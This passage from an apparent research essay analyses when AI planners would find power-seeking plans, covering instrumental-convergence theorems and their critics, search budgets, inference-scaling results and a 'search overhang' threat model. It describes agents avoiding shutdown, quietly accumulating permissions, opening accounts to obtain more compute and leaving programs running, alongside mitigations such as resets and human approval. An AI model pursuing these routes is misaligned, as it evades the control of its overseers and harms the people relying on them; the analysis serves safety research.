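In his dissertation, Turner (2022) concluded from these results that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most goals conflict with ours. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems show much less. Power may be useful for many goals even if not many agents pursue it, and agents may pursue it without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he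 could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would disempower people, but the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

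This objection weakens predictions of a takeover more than predictions of smaller kinds of power-seeking. An agent can avoid a shutdown or keep a login without having takeover as a goal, and it would still have kept something its users did not intend it to keep.

Another objection concerns counting states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland, but it can never leave or do anything there except count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, which gives designers an easy fix for the danger. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent would realise that all these states are much the same and treat Dreamland like an ordinary shutdown. But then we can learn little from the number of states about what agents will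 do.

Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of Montezuma's Revenge suggests a partial reply. When the objective depends only on which items the player holds, the rearrangements swap the values of items, so a thousand extra screens with the same items don't change the count. The tendency then depends on which features of the world affect the objective. Dreamland no longer distorts the result, but applying the theorem now requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, a requirement the original argument was meant to avoid.

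Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rate helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more criminal versions of his values without making him more likely to commit a crime. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he also complained that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. Designers choose rewards with care, so we may learn little about the systems they will build by counting all possible rewards equally.

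Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some shuffled versions of it may be more likely than others. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on how hard it is to specify goals, which the theorems don't cover. Thorstad seems right that the theorems alone don't show how likely any particular system is to seek power.

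Tarsney (2025) gives the best defence of the basic idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney compares branches of a decision tree by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. A branch can also extend the available lotteries in every direction, which might happen if extra money or computing power raised the agent's chance of success whatever its goal. The agent then chooses that branch with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

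Tarsney admits that real choices seldom have this structure, because most close off some possibilities while opening others. He concludes that the claim that power is useful by default has some truth, but may often fail to predict what an agent will do. It is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. His proof also assumes a perfect search, because his agent compares every strategy open to it.

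Whether an agent's goals would favour power therefore remains an open question. The sampling bound holds either way, but it depends on how the planner gets its candidates. If the objective favours the eight-step plan, a planner could reach it in several ways with very little search.

### Search done in advance

A planner needs less search at run time if much of the search was done during training and its results were stored in the network's weights. This is called amortised search, and MuZero partly relies on it. During training, its policy shifts towards the moves that earlier searches ranked highly, and its value function learns to predict the results. A later search can then start from good moves and stop after looking only a few steps ahead.

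In chess, a network can learn much of what an engine finds by searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) used the engine Stockfish to rate every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. A single copy of the engine would have needed about 24 years to produce these 15 billion ratings. The researchers then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the ratings. The largest networks played at grandmaster level in fast games against people, without any explicit search at run time.

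*Stop Regressing* (2024) gives a rough estimate of how much run-time search such training can replace. It used the same kind of data, but trained the network to predict a spread of possible ratings instead of a single number. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the improved network matched a version of AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, that ran 400 simulations of tree search.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied another chess network, BT4 from the Leela Chess Zero project, whose training combines self-play with Monte Carlo tree search. BT4 plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of a network recognising a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. The network finds the only move that draws and rates the position as a draw. A program relying on search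 might have to look very far ahead to see that neither side can make progress.

The same process could store a power-seeking plan. If a planner samples 100 million eight-step sequences during training, it has a 63% chance of finding the dangerous one. If training then rewards it for carrying out that plan, the policy may learn to propose the plan immediately, and the finished system would need only one candidate. Or the value function may learn to give each correct step a higher value. The planner could then find the plan one step at a time by scoring only 80 actions.

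Amortised search is well demonstrated for chess, but its extension to power-seeking is a conjecture, because a network can only store what it learned in training or can generalise from it. The Stockfish ratings covered the same kind of positions that the chess networks would later face. DQN's training never reached the second room of Montezuma's Revenge, so its weights contained no information about how to get there. Developers could block this route to power-seeking by keeping opportunities to gain power out of training, or by making sure that the system does not benefit from them. Limiting run-time search would not block it, and anyone who applies the sampling bound should also count the plans tried in training.

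### Fewer, larger steps

The dangerous plan in the example is rare because it takes eight exact steps. A planner that works with more abstract actions may need fewer. Suppose it still has ten options at each step but can carry out the dangerous plan in three high-level steps instead of eight. There are then only 1,000 possible plans. A planner with 10,000 samples finds the dangerous one more than 99.99% of the time, and even one with 100 samples finds it 9.5% of the time.

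An action such as "rent a server" can stand for dozens of clicks and commands, which a separate routine carries out, so the planner never has to search through them. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar distinction when they compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who moves at random would probably stay in the first room. But a decision rule could instead pick one reachable final screen at random and then carry out a policy that gets there. This rule considers only one candidate, but it will usually leave the room because most of the screens lie outside it.

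The arithmetic is certain if high-level actions work reliably, and the robot arms described earlier show that nearby intermediate goals make useful plans much easier to find. But the same abstractions do not necessarily shorten dangerous plans. Engineers can widen the gap in length between useful and dangerous plans by supplying high-level actions that serve only the intended task. For example, a useful plan of seven exact steps might shrink to three, while the dangerous plan still takes eight.

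General-purpose tools, such as a command that runs any program or spends any sum of money, are as convenient for gaining power as for doing the task. Developers can block this route by restricting what each tool does, or by requiring a person's approval for actions that could give the agent lasting access or resources. The person has to approve the high-level action before the agent carries it out, since each low-level command may look harmless.

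### Better guesses

The example also assumes that the planner chooses blindly among its ten actions. A planner that has learned which steps tend to follow one another can do much better. If it proposes each right step with probability 0.5, then the probability of proposing all eight is

$$p = 0.5^8 = \frac{1}{256}.$$

| Chance of proposing each right step | Chance of proposing all eight | Samples for an even chance of finding the plan |
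|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 million | about 69 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 390,625 | about 271,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 256 | about 177 |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 6 | 4 |

Abstraction makes the effect stronger. If the dangerous plan takes three high-level choices and the planner gets each one right half the time, a single sample has a one in eight chance of being that plan, and ten samples have a 74% chance of including it.

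A language model is a natural source of such guesses. People have written at length about how to win elections, run companies, break into computers and overthrow governments, and a model trained on these texts may be able to suggest the next step. Better guesses help with ordinary tasks, as Alrasheed and colleagues found with their robot arms, but it is a conjecture that a language model would supply equally good guesses for power-seeking.

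Human data could also make such plans less likely, since people rarely try to seize power at work. A language model may know how a coup proceeds but almost never propose starting one. Suppose it proposes the first step once in 1,000 samples, then gets each of the other seven steps right half the time. Then $p$ is about 1 in 128,000, and a planner with 10,000 samples finds the plan 7.5% of the time. This $p$ is much safer than 1 in 256, but the planner is still 750 times as likely to find the plan as it would be with blind guesses.

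Thorstad has some evidence that language models would be reluctant to propose harmful plans. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what the same model would propose when somebody uses it to generate thousands of plans.

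To restore the original margin, with $p$ back at 1 in 100 million, the model would have to be so reluctant that it proposes the first step less than once in about 780,000 samples. Testers would need more than two million samples without one such proposal to establish this with 95% confidence. Developers can also filter proposals before the planner scores them, which helps as long as the filter recognises the first step as dangerous. However, early steps, such as asking for access or looking up how a system works, often look the most innocent.

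### Many short-sighted decisions

An agent may accumulate power without considering a plan to do so. Most planners search again after every few actions. If each small search favours a convenient option that also gives the agent a little more access, these gains can add up.

Suppose the eight steps are now eight permissions, which the agent can collect in any order. At each decision, it has a 1% chance of picking up any given permission because doing so happens to be convenient for its current task, and nobody revokes any. The chance that it holds all eight is 2.6% after 100 decisions, 67% after 300, and 95% after 500. A plan for using all eight together might then be only one step long, even though the agent has not sought power in the ordinary sense.

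The closest theorem is Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open, which holds at every discount rate and so covers agents that care very little about the future. But the discount rate sets how much an agent cares about later rewards, not how far ahead it can predict, and the theorem still assumes an optimal policy. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the tendency to keep options open can also disappear, leaving the action with more options tied with the action with fewer.

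It is a conjecture that a planner that searches badly will drift towards power through a series of short-sighted decisions. This would require the power-gaining options to keep looking at least as good as the alternatives at each decision, which doesn't always happen. In the trap that Coquelin and Munos built for tree search, each step towards the prize lowered the visible reward, so a short-sighted planner would have left the path at the first opportunity. Similarly, a player in Montezuma's Revenge who rates only immediate actions will usually die.

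Operators can effectively block this by regularly removing what the agent has accumulated. If they cancel all permissions after every 50 decisions, the agent has a 0.06% chance of collecting all eight before the next reset. Over 500 decisions, its chance is about 0.6%, compared with 95% without resets. The operators must also erase stored notes and stop any programs the agent has left running, or it may regain access faster than it first did.

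### Getting more compute first

A planner that cannot find the eight-step plan might still find a way to get more compute. Suppose that two exact steps, such as opening an account and starting a larger copy of the search, would give it 10,000 times as much. One in 100 random proposals begins with those two steps, so a planner with 10,000 samples will almost certainly find them. Its next search can sample 100 million plans and has a 63% chance of finding the dangerous one. The original limit does almost nothing to prevent this, because the planner does the hard part of the search after getting the extra compute.

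Finding the first step is easy, but the planner must also have a reason to take it. It has to predict that more compute will help without knowing what plan the larger search will find. The example in Turner and colleagues' appendix shows how large the benefit could be. An agent that can reach three of the five end states expects a reward of 3/4 from the best of them. If it learned to reach all five, it would expect 5/6, so it should be willing to accept any loss of reward smaller than 1/12 in exchange for the improvement. Turner and colleagues therefore say that bounded agents gain power by improving their own policies.

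Tarsney's theorem supports the same conclusion, since compute is one of his examples of a resource that could help with any goal. He also notes that free information never hurts an ideal agent, which can always ignore it. These are proofs about ideal agents, and Tarsney says that treating real resources as useful for every end involves quite a bit of idealisation. Applying the proofs to a weak planner also requires assuming that it can recognise the benefit.

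Many planners, including AlphaGo, MuZero and the robot arms, cannot work out that more compute would help them, because their world models leave out the computer that runs the search. A language-model agent may be able to work this out, because its training text describes computers. Even then, more compute is useless if it would arrive after the deadline, and it may not be worth the effort for an easy task.

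Developers can keep the budget setting and the accounts that pay for computing out of the agent's reach. Each additional permission the agent must obtain also makes it harder to find a way to get more compute. If getting more compute takes six exact steps instead of two, a planner with 10,000 blind samples has only a 1% chance of finding them in a single search. But the chance rises to 63% over 100 independent searches, and better guesses or higher-level actions could raise it further.

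## What extra inference compute adds to a trained system

In the eight-step example, multiplying the search budget by 10,000 raises the planner's chance of finding the dangerous plan from almost zero to 63%. That figure comes from a calculation for blind sampling, but researchers have also measured how much real systems improve with a larger budget and unchanged weights. Their tests cover ordinary tasks such as games, programming and mathematics, not power-seeking. Most systems improve, but each further gain takes more compute than the last, and on some tasks the gains soon stop.

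### Search in games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. During training, the programs searched a tree of 64 positions for every move. Jones then took networks from various stages of training and had them play with trees of between 1 and 512 positions. Larger trees made the same network much stronger, but the gains followed an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

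Jones also found that for every tenfold increase in training compute, a network needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, until it needed no search beyond a single position. If the same rate applied to finding the dangerous plan, which nobody has shown, three or four tenfold increases in training compute would use up a 10,000-fold safety margin.

In Hex, a program with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two games in three. Jones notes that the same odds arise in a toy game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. The toy player works like the sampling planner described earlier. Jones says the match may be a coincidence unless it also appears in other games. He also looked for sudden jumps in skill as compute grew and found none, but he warns that this may be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

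Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found much smaller returns to search with MuZero. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, controlling simulated bodies, Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Limiting how deep MuZero searched during training made little difference on most tasks. Even in Go and Sokoban, looking two moves ahead was enough for it to learn a reasonable policy.

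Hamrick and colleagues found that search after training added only 7.4 percentage points over no search. With 625 simulations per move, the agents scored 4.7 points lower than with their usual 10 to 50. The researchers suspected that errors in the learned world model were building up, so they replaced it with the real simulator. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, partly because the simulator exposed hidden information, but the median gain across tasks was about 2 points.

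Another experiment, by Hamrick and colleagues, points to a different weakness. They replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move whether or not the policy recommends it. Scores collapsed even with the perfect simulator, probably because the value function had learned to evaluate the positions that the policy usually leads to and made large errors on others. Such an agent is therefore worst at evaluating the unusual plans that only a bigger search would reach. It may pass over a plan that would have worked, or choose one that only appears to have benefits.

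The benefit of extra search also depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, then let it search for up to 10 seconds. In Go, it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searches using the game's actual rules. In Atari games, its scores rose only slightly and levelled off at around 100 simulations.

### Larger budgets for language-model agents

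Much of the recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results on two sets of cyber tasks, for a total of 12 models. They allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, which they say is ten to a thousand times the usual defaults.

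Whenever a run grew too long for the model's working memory, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a separate model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. On the five main benchmarks, the software gave feedback in half the runs, reporting whether each answer was correct or, for medical advice, its score. In the other half, the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

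The table compares the largest budget in common use with the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tokens, usual to largest | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
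| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Total gains on TerminalBench were small only because the usual budget was already close to the largest one. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, since it comes from twelve problems and varied between models by almost as much as the average gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from a lower budget and reports that increasing it from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%.

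McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as levelled off if, at the end of the tested range, it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, none of the six models tested on TerminalBench had levelled off, nor had any of the ten tested on a set of 71 short cyber tasks. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off before 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

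A plateau is therefore specific to a particular model on a particular task, and the model's successor may not share it. The newer models solved harder problems and solved them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared token use. But AISI says that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

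These curves cannot fall, because a run gets credit from its first correct answer onwards, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. The curves therefore measure how often a search finds a correct answer, as the middle term of the sampling bound does, and somewhat overstate how often a user would get one.

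### Longer tasks need more compute

AISI also measures a model's 80% horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On the short cyber tasks, AISI estimates that the horizon of the best models rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range. Older models gained less, so the trend in horizon for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

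Longer tasks also take more tokens. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its token count $T$ with the time $h$ that a skilled person would need. The two are related roughly by

$$T \propto h^{\,b}, \qquad b \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0,$$

so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. This estimate is provisional. The data vary a lot around the trend, tasks that no model solved have no successful run to count, and AISI marks the underlying work as forthcoming. AISI also says that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens and an hour-long one millions, which is a much steeper rise than an exponent of 1 allows. Those examples are best read as loose orders of magnitude.

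If tokens were the only obstacle, then with an exponent of 1 or less, a model given 20 times the tokens should handle tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon of the best models grew only sevenfold, partly because succeeding 80% of the time is harder than succeeding once. A longer task probably also gives a model more chances to make a mistake it cannot undo.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a single 32-step exercise. Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million raised performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. Using newer models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest.

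The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours AISI estimated an expert would need, so the remaining steps were longer. In a later summary, AISI estimated that the whole exercise would take about 20 hours and reported that no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. On a separate seven-step exercise, the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, so they still lacked some of the necessary skill.

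### Why average scores rise smoothly

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If $S$ is the share of tasks solved and $T$ the token budget, this means

$$S(T) \approx a + c\,\log_2 T,$$

where $a$ and $c$ are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens brings as much improvement as going from 1 million to 2 million, and costs ten times as much. Returns on each token therefore shrink all the time, even though the curve never goes flat. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

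Blind sampling would produce the same curve if tasks varied enough in difficulty. Suppose 100 tasks have single-attempt success probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000. An agent usually needs about $1/p$ attempts to solve a task if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The tasks span four factors of ten, so in the middle of the range each tenfold increase in attempts lets the agent solve about 25 more tasks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same straight line from a different model, in which reasoning is a random path through a network of skills.

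A smooth average is a poor guide to any single task, because an agent can go from almost never solving it to almost always solving it over a fairly narrow range of budgets. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, notes that gains sometimes follow a power law instead of a straight line, or no consistent pattern. It quotes results for AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on its first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

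Irregular suggests judging whether a larger token budget is worth its cost by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10.

### Knowing when an answer is right

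A larger budget helps most when an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts on average. In 300 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is right. If the agent can test its answers, it can keep trying until one passes. If it has to choose the most common answer, it will almost certainly be wrong when a particular wrong answer comes up more often than the right one, and further attempts only make that error more likely.

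METR quotes a similar 2024 finding by Brown and colleagues. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of samples increased by four orders of magnitude. But where no program could check the answers, the results from voting and learned scoring stopped improving after several hundred samples.

On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. The models had no tools for checking their answers on this benchmark. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks. On two of those, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, models can run code and see the results, which probably gives them much of the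 feedback they need.

Many runs without feedback ended long before the tokens ran out. On four of the five benchmarks, more than 90% of these runs stopped because the model kept giving equivalent answers. The sampling formula assumes independent draws, but a model's tenth answer may be nearly the same as its ninth, so a budget of 10 million tokens can produce only a few different attempts.

Splitting the budget across separate attempts partly overcomes the plateau seen with longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total budget, counting a success if any of the ten solved the task. On HealthBench, where longer runs barely helped, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. It rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and by 3 to 6 points on the other benchmarks. The HealthBench plateau therefore came partly from spending the whole budget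 on a single run. But this measure assumes that someone can pick the best of the ten answers, which is hard with medical advice.

These results matter for power-seeking because an agent can check some steps much more easily than others. It can see at once whether a password works or a program is still running, but it cannot easily test in advance whether its users will notice something in three months or whether an elaborate takeover would succeed. The improvements AISI measured on cyber tasks probably carry over better to small, checkable gains of access than to long plans that depend on how people react.

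### How much training a larger budget can replace

Jones's exchange rate comes from a single board game. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for a similar rate among language models. He wanted to know whether limits on training compute would still restrain a model if its users could make up the difference with more compute at run time.

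Models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that models trained with a tenth of the compute need about $10^{1.4}$, or 25, times as much inference compute. However, his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about $10^{1.2}$, which is close to Jones's 15. Both 25 and 14 fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100.

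The rate is rough because it comes from one score on one benchmark and compares different models rather than one model at several budgets. Most of the training figures for closed models are estimates. The trade also has limits, because a model whose performance has levelled off cannot match a better-trained one however many tokens it uses.

Ruiloba Portilla's closest thing to a controlled test uses two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which came out together and can reason at low, medium or high effort. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. In general, the larger model gained more on harder benchmarks, which suggests that extra inference compute is a poor substitute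 for training on difficult tasks.

Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores flattened once models used enough tokens on all four benchmarks he examined most closely. The pattern held for models from every half-year period, although newer ones could generally use more tokens before their scores flattened. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's results on cyber tasks, because the two analyses measure different things. Ruiloba Portilla grouped published scores by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best in each group. The models in the highest group may be wordier than the others, so a flat line across groups does not show that any one model has stopped improving. His data also leave out repeated attempts, and three of his four benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, which usually give a model less to check than a computer it can operate.

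### Searching inside a world model

The language-model agents that AISI tested can use extra compute to run more commands and get back their actual results. An explicit planner works differently. When a robot planner evaluates another thousand action sequences, all the results come from the same world model, so the extra search cannot correct a mistake in that model.

Such mistakes also build up with depth, as they do in MuZero. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one error spoils everything after it, the model is right about an eight-step plan 66% of the time and a fifty-step plan only 8% of the time. Real errors are usually partial, and some are harmless, but measured results show a similar problem. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a cross-entropy planner on four simulated control tasks without changing the trained networks. Planning further ahead than 6 to 14 steps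 lowered the score on three of the four and made each decision take 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

A more accurate world model does not necessarily extend this range. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel on a navigation task. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of up to seven, but the least accurate version planned best over long distances. At the longer distance, the other two did worse than random actions. Judging these versions by one-step accuracy would therefore have misidentified the best long-range planner. The researchers lacked the resources for the training runs needed to find out why the less accurate version did better.

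A larger search can also make errors more harmful. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a planner may give high scores to action sequences that would never succeed in reality, because it searches for whatever its world model rates highly. If errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the largest overestimate averages about 2.5 standard deviations among 100 candidates and about 3.9 among 10,000. If the candidates are about equally good, the planner will tend to choose the most overestimated one.

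With a larger budget, such a planner might try to gain power in a way that works only in its world model. The attempt would probably fail, but it could still do damage. Replanning doesn't help if the first action is harmful and irreversible.

Engineers can reduce these problems by training several world models and distrusting plans on which the models disagree, or by letting the planner predict in larger jumps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared two models trained on recordings of robots. The model that predicted in small steps was more accurate up to about one second ahead, but a single jump by the coarser model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says that none of the known remedies eliminates compounding errors.

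Extra inference compute helps some explicit planners. *World-in-World* (2025) tested world models in four simulated environments where agents act and observe the results, and found that more inference compute substantially improved task success. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) studied a planner that joins short pieces into a long plan. Using more compute to resample the pieces raised the planner's success rate, but the improvement shrank as plans grew longer.

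In that experiment, changing the search method helped more than increasing the budget alone. On a toy problem with a horizon of 20, the planner reached a 100% success rate once it discarded unpromising partial plans early, which added only about 5% to its running time.

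## How a larger budget could unlock a dangerous plan without retraining

A planner that misses the eight-step plan with a small budget will probably find it with a much larger one. Nobody has to change its weights, objective or world model, so a developer who tested the system before release may see no reason to test it again. How likely this is depends on how much more compute someone could give the system than its testers did, and on how abruptly the search goes from missing a plan to finding it.

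### From spare hardware to spare search

The word "overhang" originally referred to hardware. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg considered what would happen if computers kept improving while nobody could write the software for human-level AI. Sandberg summarized the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware will be far better than necessary by the time somebody writes the software, and the makers can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that a late breakthrough would be more sudden than an early one, and more dangerous because societies would be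 unprepared.

*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed and to find an internet of other computers to take over. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom, describes AI systems that copy themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumber people. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group, summarizes Bostrom's point in his book *Superintelligence* that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. One reader there thought that AI projects had probably used up any hardware overhang already, and that an overhang could only happen once anyway.

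In *Hardware overhang* (2018), AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, defines the term as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of computing hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists.

In a search overhang, the software already exists, but no one has yet run it with more compute. That compute could come from chips already in use. A data centre that serves a million customers may have no spare capacity, but its owner could move all its chips to one task. Earlier writers worried mainly about many AI systems appearing at once, whereas the worry here is that a single system will search long enough to find a dangerous plan it had always missed.

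### Three budgets

Call the budget at which people tested a system $N_{\text{test}}$, and the largest budget that anyone with access to the system could spend $N_{\max}$. Let $N_d$ be the budget at which the system has an even chance of finding a particular dangerous plan. Testers will probably miss the plan, and somebody could unlock it later, if

$$N_{\text{test}} < N_d \le N_{\max}.$$

If $N_d$ is well below the tested budget, the testers will probably see the plan, and the developer can deal with it before release. If $N_d$ is far above the largest possible budget, nobody can unlock the plan for now. A system that runs at its tested budget has a safety margin of $N_d/N_{\text{test}}$, which only helps if it is larger than $N_{\max}/N_{\text{test}}$, the factor by which somebody could raise the budget.

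The second ratio may be 100,000 or more. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown puts the usual budget for a safety evaluation below 100 dollars, while a determined state could easily spend 10 million dollars on inference. Brown is concerned with people who want a model's help with cyberattacks or with nuclear and biological weapons, but the gap matters in the same way for any plan that a system finds only with a larger budget, including a plan to seek power for itself.

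A gap of 100,000 exceeds the eight-step planner's margin of 10,000. If testers gave the planner 10,000 samples, the state could give it a billion, and the planner would almost certainly find the plan. It would also have a 63% chance of finding a nine-step plan, but only 9.5% for ten steps and about 1% for eleven. For a planner that guesses blindly among ten actions, the larger budget therefore adds about five exact steps to the length of plan it can find with the same chance of success. For one that guesses each step right half the time, it adds nearly 17.

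A larger budget also makes a language-model agent more likely to find a dangerous plan, because it pays for more runs. Runs in AISI's cyber tests averaged about 10 dollars each. At that price, 100 dollars buys ten runs and 10 million dollars buys a million. If an agent finds a certain dangerous plan once in 10,000 runs on average, it has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it in ten runs, but would find it about a hundred times in a million runs.

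None of the three budgets is fixed. Brown suggests that capabilities that cost $1 million today might cost $100 next year. A price drop that large would eliminate the eight-step planner's entire safety margin even if its owner spent no more money. AISI also expects more people to be able to afford larger budgets as tokens get cheaper.

$N_d$ can also fall, because a better search method may find the same plan with less computation. Language-model agents run inside scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and memory or lets several copies work together. Brown notes that scaffolds can now keep models working for days or weeks. A customer who builds a better scaffold may need less compute to reach the same plan, so the developer's tests are a poor guide to $N_d$ unless the testers searched about as well as later users will.

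Outsiders may not need much expertise to raise the budget, as AISI found with its 32-step exercise. So a developer who sells access to a model cannot assume that $N_{\max}$ is the developer's own budget, unless the service imposes a limit.

### How quickly the chance rises

For independent samples, the chance of finding a plan goes from unlikely to nearly certain over a range that is the same for every rare plan. If each sample has a small probability $p$ of being the plan, the chance of finding it with $N$ samples is about $1-e^{-pN}$. To reach a chance of $c$, the planner therefore needs

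$$N(c) \approx \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{1-c}.$$

When we compare two budgets, $p$ cancels out:

$$\frac{N(0.99)}{N(0.10)} = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 44.$$

A 44-fold increase in the search budget raises the planner's chance of finding a dangerous plan from 10% to 99%, whether that plan is one in a thousand candidates or one in a trillion.

Whether a 44-fold range counts as sudden depends on how people raise the budget. If the search starts with a 10% chance of finding the dangerous plan and a developer doubles the budget with every release, the chance rises to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and then 97%, which gives the developer several opportunities to notice. A customer who multiplies the starting budget by 100 at once raises the chance from 10% to over 99.99%. Small tests give hardly any warning, because at a hundredth of the starting budget the chance is only 0.1%.

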